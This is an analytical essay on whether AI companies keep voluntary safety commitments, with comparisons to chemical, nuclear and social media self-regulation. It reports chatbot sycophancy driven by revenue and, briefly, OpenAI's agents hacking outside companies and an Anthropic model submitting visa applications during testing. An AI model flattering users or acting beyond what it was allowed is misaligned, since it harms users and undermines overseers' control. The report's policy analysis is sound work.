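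When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, a California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm involving the chatbot, and the plaintiffs' lawyers said their cases had pushed the company to act. The strongest version of the argument concerns firms that give up revenue with no lawsuit in prospect, so the retirement isn't a counterexample to it. It does show that a company can resist devoted customers when they are few and the legal risk is large. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, and some users began rebuilding their old companion that way.

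GPT-4o had been far more valuable to OpenAI earlier. People involved in training it told the *Journal* that OpenAI had credited it with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI tried to retire the model in August 2025, when many people still wanted it, but backed down. It retired the model six months later, when newer ones accounted for nearly all use.

### A new reason to want return visits

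The code red delayed advertising only briefly. ChatGPT began showing ads around February 2026, the month OpenAI retired GPT-4o. *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026), in the trade publication MediaPost, reported that advertising reached an annual rate of $1 billion in about 200 days, though some agencies complained about poor results. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, a peak that may not last.

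OpenAI wanted growth and new subscribers when it released HH and when it declared the October Code Orange. It had no ads in ChatGPT at the time, so advertising can't explain either decision. Now that a free user's visit can earn money immediately, flattery that brings free users back is worth more to the company than it was in 2025.

Advertising still brings in little per user. Spread over roughly 1.1 billion free users, $3 billion is less than $3 each a year, while a subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year. For now, OpenAI has much more to gain from turning free users into subscribers than from showing them another ad. That would change if advertising kept growing at near its 2026 pace.

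OpenAI has moved more slowly on adult content. In 2021 it barred developers from using its models for such content, after a dispute over Replika, an app whose users often fell in love with their AI companions. OpenAI lost little from the ban while other companies ran the apps. Once it had its own consumer product to expand, it planned to lift the ban for adults. At the end of January 2026 it reported only "progress" towards a version for adults, and had begun estimating users' ages in most markets to keep minors out. The delay might reflect caution or unfinished age checks.

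### What OpenAI optimises for, and how it has grown

OpenAI's public position has changed little since 2025. It says it tests models for sycophancy before release and can block a launch over a model's behaviour. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI wrote that it was working on better ways to judge whether ChatGPT helps people in the long run. It also treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A good measure of long-term benefit could show whether they are, but OpenAI has described its own measure only in general terms.

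ChatGPT has kept growing without GPT-4o. It had about 800 million weekly users in the autumn of 2025 and 1.2 billion by December 2026. The number of paying customers has grown even faster. The Chinese news site DoNews, in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, reports more than 50 million individual subscribers in February and more than 100 million paying users in December, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same people. A less flattering default evidently didn't prevent rapid growth. It may still have slowed it, because these totals don't show how much a more flattering ChatGPT would have grown.

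Revenue has been less steady. It rose by about 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026 and then stalled, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Insiders mainly blamed the disappointing reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's November model. The testers' complaints that Forlini relays were about its coding performance rather than any lack of warmth, so the stall is weak evidence that limiting flattery reduces revenue.

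It does increase the temptation to loosen that restraint. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round and planned to sell shares to the public in 2027. Its revenue was still growing quickly in October 2025, when it last blamed a safer model for weak demand.

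## What have AI companies' promises been worth when keeping them became expensive?

After withdrawing its flattering update in April 2025, OpenAI promised to test new models for sycophancy before each release. Even an unenforceable promise can affect what a company does, because breaking it may bring bad press, unhappy staff or a lawsuit. If B is the expected cost of breaking the promise, a firm that cares only about money keeps it when

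sH + B > c + k

The invented company in the adoption rule example would save $100 million by curbing sycophancy and lose $400 million. A promise to curb it would change the company's decision only if breaking the promise cost more than $300 million. If outsiders had a one-in-four chance of noticing a breach, a breach they noticed would have to cost the company more than $1.2 billion. But if the measure cost only $5 million, the company would adopt it without any promise. So if the argument about self-regulation is right, companies should keep cheap promises more often than expensive ones.

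### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised to:

- test models for dangers, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
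- reward outsiders who report faults
- label AI-generated images and sound
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do
- study risks to society
- support work on problems such as climate change

There was no penalty for breaking any of these promises.

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed what all 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the original wording, and gave a company a 1 on an indicator if it had published evidence of doing what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

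OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. The average was 53%. The table shows some of the indicators. Its last column is a judgement about cost that is not part of the study.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence | Probable cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the company's models can do | 16 of 16 | None, since it doubles as advertising |
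| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 of 16 | Very little |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 | Staff time and perhaps some secrets |
| Test for every danger the commitment names | 2 of 16 | Specialist staff and possibly a later release |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 | Officials learn about faults early |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 | Spending, and obstacles for researchers |
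| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 | Little |

Most of the table fits the prediction. For example, every company joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the institute examine their models directly.

Cost can't explain the last row, because a large company can easily afford to teach the public about AI. Nor can it explain why eight companies showed no evidence of keeping their promise to reward outsiders who report faults, which is also cheap. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory might explain both failures if no manager's pay depended on the work, since it predicts that people neglect unmeasured tasks when they are paid for measured ones.

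Companies seem to have largely kept their promise to label AI-generated images and sound, even though labels might put users off. The eight companies that made such models scored 84% on this commitment. However, many of them follow an industry standard that attaches a record of origin to the file, which most users never see. The commitment also left out text, where labels would have cost companies more. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had developed a reliable watermark for ChatGPT's writing but had not released it. In a company survey, nearly 30% of users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

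The commitments left out the most expensive decisions. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, points out that the companies promised to release model weights "only when intended" but did not say how they would decide. None of the eight commitments set a level of danger at which a company would hold back a model. The study is therefore only a weak test of whether companies keep expensive promises. If the argument is right, companies would avoid making such promises, but a government that wants many signatures also has a reason to ask for little.

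Public documents are an imperfect guide to what companies do. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company might protect its model weights well without explaining how. The average score for weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores probably understate what the companies did. Other points were too easy to earn. A company that made no images or sound automatically received all four labelling points, as many as Apple earned in total. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

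High scores also don't prove that the promises changed anything. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better.

A company in a hurry can also satisfy an indicator and still do the work badly. OpenAI earned every point for testing its models. But Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff's security concerns months before its agents hacked into outside companies in 2026. According to company emails, executives had called for faster testing, and the appropriate security checks did not take place.

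### A promise to stop

Companies made a potentially much more expensive promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The AI Seoul Summit (2024) commitments also required each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In a safety framework, a company states which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

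The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 organisations that agreed to these commitments. By the end of 2025, 12 of them had published a framework. The other eight had failed to keep even this part of the promise, which costs little, although some of them had stopped building leading models.

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. A framework combining the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%, so each company could have improved considerably by copying its rivals. The frameworks commonly lacked a clear level of capability at which the company would pause development, which is the part of a framework most likely to cost revenue.

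### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under the first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". The score rated how dangerous a model was with its safeguards in place, and the rule made no exception based on what competitors did.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy saying that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and that it would announce any adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

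OpenAI reasoned that its own safeguards achieve less if a rival releases a dangerous system. Suppose ChatGPT refuses to help 100 people a year with a dangerous task. The refusals stop all 100 if no other chatbot will help them, but only 10 if the other 90 can get help from a rival. The safeguards then prevent 90% less harm at the same cost, so even a company that cared only about society's interests might relax them.

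But if several companies adopt the same clause, one developer that releases a model with almost no safeguards can allow all the others to relax theirs until they are only slightly stricter. The condition about overall risk offers better protection, but OpenAI itself decides whether an adjustment meets it.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He said the new framework no longer required safety tests for some fine-tuned models, and that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes.

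OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the dangers tracked under the new framework, saying it would handle it through its rules on how models behave and how customers may use them. Ten days later it released HH. Persuasion was the tracked danger closest to sycophancy, but the category concerned models that change people's beliefs, so keeping it in the framework would probably not have stopped the release.

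### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first of these frameworks. In it, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more powerful models outstripped its ability to follow the required safety procedures. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

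Anthropic weakened this promise in an October 2024 revision. Under the new terms, it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. OpenAI introduced a similar clause six months later.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause development even if its rivals did not. Its new policy separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of its safety goals. In June it added a promise to slow down if its rivals did.

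Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models. He saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

These reasons match the two-firm game, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. By the time it withdrew the promise, its models were much closer to the capabilities that might require a pause. Keeping the promise cost almost nothing while those capabilities were far away, but the likely cost rose as they got closer.

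Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, read a draft of the new policy and told *Time* that Anthropic seemed to be moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. Painter welcomed the emphasis on public reporting, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

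The revision is strong evidence that companies abandon expensive promises under competitive pressure, but weaker evidence about how they act. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had established that its policy required them. It also delayed its next big training run after dropping the general promise to pause. Still, a fixed rule lets outsiders identify when a company has broken its word, which they can't do if the company has left the decision to its own judgment.

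### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign this one.

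The accord has four points:

1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment.
2. The staff who oversee the models have enough authority to stop them hacking into other systems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of the board reviews the internal and external reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The text suggests that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense. But *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on the same day Trump promised not to limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails".

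These promises are relatively cheap to keep. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. The published descriptions of the four points don't mention sycophancy, and none requires a company to delay a release, accept fewer users or correct every fault an auditor finds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after the meeting that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", but where that is true, companies have little need of a promise.

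Reactions were mixed. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the framework "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the harm.

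The government has since taken some steps to implement the accord. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, Trump appointed four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with no statutory authority. In October the task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the task force acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing.

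On 15 October the task force adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Harm to users from flattering chatbots does not obviously fit any of them.

On 3 December, the companies agreed to specific dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they would form an internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027, they would have minimum standards for the controls and would "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

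The accord's dates make it easier to check, but it lacks important details. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies promised to monitor "critical areas" of model behaviour, but IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), relaying a report by Semafor, says nobody has fully defined these areas. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited, but the question is fair because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

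Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role in the industry, and allow the public to verify them. The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments by requiring auditors. But its four terms are the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for companies that mainly build models. The auditors' reports go to a committee of each company's board, and the public may never see them.

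### The case for voluntary promises

Defenders of voluntary promises can accept that companies break some of them. Promises may still set a precedent for later rules, make bad conduct more damaging to a company's reputation, and expose the company to legal claims if it misleads people. They also let companies try out different methods before a government settles on one.

The evidence is strongest that voluntary promises set precedents. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, OpenAI followed within months, and the Seoul commitments made such frameworks an international expectation. Some laws now require large developers to have one. Voluntary promises can also outlast a change of government. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the voluntary commitments of 2023 remained in place.

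But a voluntary promise can also take the place of a law. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. In 2026 Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" while opposing federal legislation. If the accord makes Congress less willing to act, it could reduce safety overall even if every company keeps its promises.

Reputation has had some influence. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74% in the study of the 2023 commitments, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes guidance on meeting commitments, and its members may not want to look worse than each other. But companies that already cared more about safety may have been more likely to join.

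A promise can affect a company's reputation only if somebody checks whether the company kept it. The White House set up no system for monitoring the 2023 commitments. A year later, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories about their progress, and six replied. The detailed scores came out only in 2025. Even close attention may not be enough when a promise is expensive to keep. Anthropic could expect criticism when it announced its retreat from the commitment to pause, so it evidently thought keeping the commitment would be worse.

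The legal case for holding companies to their safety promises is plausible but largely untested. American consumer law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies. The agency could make a similar case against a company that promised a particular safety test and secretly skipped it. Investors who lost money because of false statements about safety could also sue.

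The lawsuits described so far mostly concern harm rather than broken promises. For example, a class action over the hacking by OpenAI's agents alleges that the company violated a computer-fraud law. Trump has shown little interest in using consumer law to hold AI companies to their promises. When he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission.

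The threat of legal action also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, especially if they doubt they will keep them, because vague promises are harder to enforce. A court could fairly easily tell whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December, but would find it much harder to decide whether the company had "empowered" its safety team, as the 2023 commitments required, or had sincerely aimed to hold a board meeting.

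## What happened when other industries regulated themselves?

AI companies' promises are only a few years old, and outsiders have checked few of them closely. The American chemical and nuclear industries have regulated themselves for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. Social media has no comparable industry programme, but of the three industries, its business is the most similar to that of a free chatbot.

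### The chemical industry's code

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and many Americans blamed the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that most people did not distinguish one company from another. Careful firms therefore suffered for the mistakes of careless ones. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

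The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, companies had to keep reducing waste, but could decide how much and where. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

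King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using a federal register in which factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry.

Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, partly because few firms joined or left. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it did harm. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but the firms whose improvement sped up after 1990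 were the non-members.

Dirtier firms may join because they find pollution hard to reduce, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. In an example from an earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, political pressure over a New Jersey plant might persuade Dow Chemical to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. If the Louisiana plant's emissions then diverged from those of similar plants, membership would be the likely cause.

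The published study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing three to four years of progress. The earlier version used a smaller sample and found increases of 7 to 9% in only some of its calculations. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

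### Why weak performers join

A made-up example shows how a voluntary code can attract polluters and then make them less careful. Suppose lawsuits and protests cost a dirty firm $8 million a year and a clean one $2 million. Cleaning up costs $5 million a year. Joining the code costs $0.5 million and halves the cost of lawsuits and protests, because outsiders assume that members are responsible.

| | Stays dirty | Cleans up |
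|---|---|---|
| **Not a member** | $8 million | $7 million |
| **Member, nobody checks** | $4.5 million | $6.5 million |
| **Member, outsiders check** | Not allowed | $6.5 million |

Without the programme, the firm cleans up, because that costs $7 million and staying dirty costs $8 million. If it can join without being checked, it joins and stays dirty, which costs $4.5 million. Joining saves a dirty firm $3.5 million but a clean firm only $0.5 million, so dirty firms have more reason to join. If outsiders check firms and exclude the dirty ones, the cheapest choice is to clean up and join, which costs $6.5 million.

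King and Lenox call unchecked self-regulation a "smoke screen" because it hides differences between firms that outsiders could otherwise use to pressure the worst ones. They propose that "informed outsiders" impose penalties.

The programme did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership made accidents less likely. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while steady emissions mostly harm the neighbours. In terms of the adoption rule, the firm bears a larger share of the harm from accidents, so it has more use for advice on preventing them.

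The association began rebuilding the programme in 2002. Its spokesman told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. From 2005 every member had to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. This removed the cheapest option in the example, which was to join and change nothing. The two pollution studies can't show whether it also reduced pollution, because their data end in 1996 and 2001. A certifier can confirm that a company has a system for managing waste without requiring it to emit less.

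### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, the American nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its plants. The standard account is Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title comes from a utility executive's remark that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". One more accident might have led the government to close every nuclear plant in the country, since electricity could also come from coal or gas.

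The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model for the oil industry and described how its inspections worked around 2010. Every two years, a team of about 20 inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, but not from the utility being inspected. They spent two weeks on site and several more on preparation and review.

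INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every grade. The head of a utility whose site received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One executive interviewed by Rees called this "management by embarrassment". *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes the executive's recollection that the heads of the best plants puffed up with pride while those with 4s and 5s grew uneasy.

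Peer review works best when the reviewers can judge the work and speak freely. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could hire people who understood a reactor as well as its operators did. But it at first circulated its reports throughout the industry, and Rees found that inspectors softened their language because chief executives feared the consequences of blunt criticism. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner. Its head said this made discussions more candid, but it also left the public unable to check them.

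Utilities faced financial and regulatory pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer could see INPO's grades and charged well-run sites less. It also required utilities to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight, and by the time of the commission's report no utility had ever left INPO. INPO told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant, about serious problems.

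From December 1984, inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own oversight body, reported serious failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. The plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, resisted INPO's pressure through repeated inspections and letters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure had failed for years, but it became much more effective once the plant needed the regulator's consent to reopen.

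Some in the industry give the regulator less credit. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributed INPO's success to private peer review and the involvement of chief executives rather than to federal authority or penalties. Michael Morris, who chaired the utility American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at its nuclear plant but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units. Critics also considered the NRC weak, and the watchdog group POGO argued in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that the agency had largely left the industry to regulate itself. Nobody can say exactly how much INPO, the insurer and the NRC each contributed, because all three operated at once. But even a weak regulator that rarely closes a plant gives the plant's owner a reason to listen to an inspector.

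American nuclear plants had no major accident in the three decades after Three Mile Island, and workers' collective exposure to radiation fell to about a sixth of its level in the 1980s. Taylor and Wolak credit INPO, but also changes at the NRC, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and rules that rewarded utilities for keeping their reactors running.

INPO is a weaker counterexample to the argument about self-regulation than it first appears, because much of what it asked for probably raised revenue. An idle reactor earns nothing, so preventing breakdowns improves both safety and sales. Nuclear plants produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010.

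Utilities also had little to gain from taking risks, because regulators set their prices and most did not compete for customers. Taylor and Wolak warned that this was changing as plants began to sell power in open markets. At an ordinary price of $60 per megawatt-hour, a plant with running costs of $15 per megawatt-hour makes $45 on each megawatt-hour it sells. In the summer of 2011, Texas prices reached $3,000, at which the same plant would make $2,985. For a 1,000-megawatt plant, that is almost $3 million an hour instead of $45,000. When prices are that high, an owner who suspects a fault has a strong reason to keep the plant running.

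### Facebook's ranking and the fixes that reduced use

In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts higher in users' feeds if they were likely to provoke interaction. According to internal documents published by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30. A post with ten substantial, angry comments could therefore score as much as one with 300 likes. Staff warned that this system rewarded outrage.

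The documents also show that staff had found that posts predicted to spread through long chains of resharing were more likely to be false or divisive, and had suggested that Facebook stop boosting them. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. But notes from an April 2020 meeting record that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not want to extend the change if it would materially reduce interaction.

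The *New York Times* reported a similar case in November 2020. Facebook had trained software to recognise posts that users would consider "bad for the world" and show them to fewer people. In a test, the software reduced objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. The company adopted a weaker version that left more objectionable content in place and did not reduce visits.

This is almost exactly what should happen if the argument is right. The measure worked, but an A/B test showed that it hurt Facebook's business, and the company kept only the part that didn't. This case is also better evidence than OpenAI's release of its flattering update, because Facebook knew the measure worked before weakening it.

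Other episodes fit less well. In late 2017 Facebook showed fewer viral videos, which Zuckerberg said had reduced time on the site by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. He argued that the change would strengthen the business in the long run, but the immediate loss was real. The *Washington Post* reported that when Facebook stopped giving any weight to the angry emoji in 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and were just as active as before. Staff had argued for years over a drop in activity that did not occur. Companies may reject some safety measures because they overestimate how much they would lose.

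### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

The lawsuits that reached trial in 2026 mainly concerned children, not the ranking of news. States and families accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive and of hiding what it knew about the harm. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that when the states' federal trial opened in August, their lawyer said Meta had put profits before safety, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class.

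Two juries had already found against Meta. One in Los Angeles held it responsible in a case about social media addiction, and Meta appealed the verdict in July (Bangor Daily News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The other, in New Mexico, found thousands of violations in March, which led to a $375 million penalty. In August the judge there ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to change its products (ABC News, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026). Users under 18 would be limited to 90 hours a month, and the platforms would have to carry warnings. The limit is about three hours a day, so it affects only heavy users, but it directly reduces the use that Meta earns money from. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict.

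On 26 August, in the second week of the federal trial, Meta settled with dozens of states. The settlement was worth $17 billion and included stronger child-safety measures, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Other outlets put the sum at $16.68 billion or at up to $18 billion. Florida's attorney general refused to join because the terms weren't tough enough. In October, Meta settled with a teenager who had blamed its platforms for her depression and eating disorder, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Settlements change what a company pays and does, but they don't establish that the allegations were true.

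Meta's $17 billion settlement was very large, but it came late. If Meta had foreseen that bill in 2018, eight years ahead, it would have valued it at about $5.6 billion at a discount rate of 15%, or a tenth of its revenue that year. It might well have accepted that as a cost of growth. The states had sought around $200 billion, according to Education Week's *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026). At the same discount rate, that would have been about $65 billion in 2018, more than a full year's revenue. Liability can therefore deter a company even after a long delay, but only if the company expects to pay far more than Meta did.

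### Doing just enough to prevent a law

A company may regulate itself because it expects the government to regulate it otherwise. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a game. Companies first choose how much to restrain themselves. People who want stricter rules then decide whether to pay the cost of organising a campaign. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Companies can avoid this by restraining themselves just enough that a campaign isn't worth the cost.

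In a simplified version, a law would bring the campaigners benefits worth B, and a voluntary measure would bring them V. A campaign costs F and succeeds with probability p, so its expected gain is p(B − V) − F. Nobody campaigns if

V ≥ B − F/p

Suppose a law is worth $100 million to campaigners and a campaign for it costs them $30 million. If the campaign is certain to succeed, companies have to offer a voluntary measure worth $70 million to prevent it. If the chance of success is 50%, $40 million is enough, and if it is 30% or less, companies need not offer anything. Voluntary restraint is therefore greatest where a law is most likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found support for this in data on toxic emissions, which fell faster where more people belonged to conservation groups.

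Such a bargain can leave everyone better off. In the example where campaigners are certain to succeed, they gain a net $70 million either way, because obtaining a law would cost them $30 million. If complying with the law would cost companies $60 million and the voluntary measure costs $35 million, companies save $25 million plus whatever they would have spent on lobbying.

But campaigners bargain only for themselves. Suppose the law would also bring $200 million of benefits to people outside the campaign, and the voluntary measure would bring them $140 million. After all costs, society would gain $210 million from the law but only $175 million from the voluntary measure. Sycophancy is likely to produce this result, since users who enjoy flattery won't campaign against it and their relatives may never connect a bad decision to a chatbot.

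Society also loses if companies do less than they led the government to expect. The Deepwater Horizon commission describes how American power companies opposed regulation of toxic coal ash and offered a voluntary plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency then backed away from regulating the ash. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of it.

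For years the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, resisted a rule that would have made every offshore drilling company run a complete safety management system. Some European countries already required something similar. From 2004 to 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, though many of the same companies operated in both. Local conditions and working cultures may explain some of the gap, but a company's general commitment to safety can't explain why its record differed between the two regions.

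### When self-regulation works, and how AI compares

Andrew King, who had studied Responsible Care with Lenox, later concluded that successful programmes need an outside force to discipline members, such as the threat of regulation. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that they need clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and a forum for revising the rules. The cases also suggest that, for self-regulation to work, one firm's failure must hurt the others and firms must not gain much by breaking the agreed rules.

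| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one firm's failure hurt the rest? | Yes | Yes, severely | Somewhat | For a catastrophe, probably; for sycophancy, less |
| Do firms compete for customers? | Yes | Very little at first | Yes | Yes |
| Who checks? | The firm itself | Experts from other firms | Mostly the firm itself | The firm, plus outside testers it admits |
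| Who can punish? | The association, which didn't | Insurer and regulator | Courts, years later | Mostly courts so far |
| Does safety raise revenue? | Sometimes | Often | Seldom | Only if the chatbot flatters more than users like |

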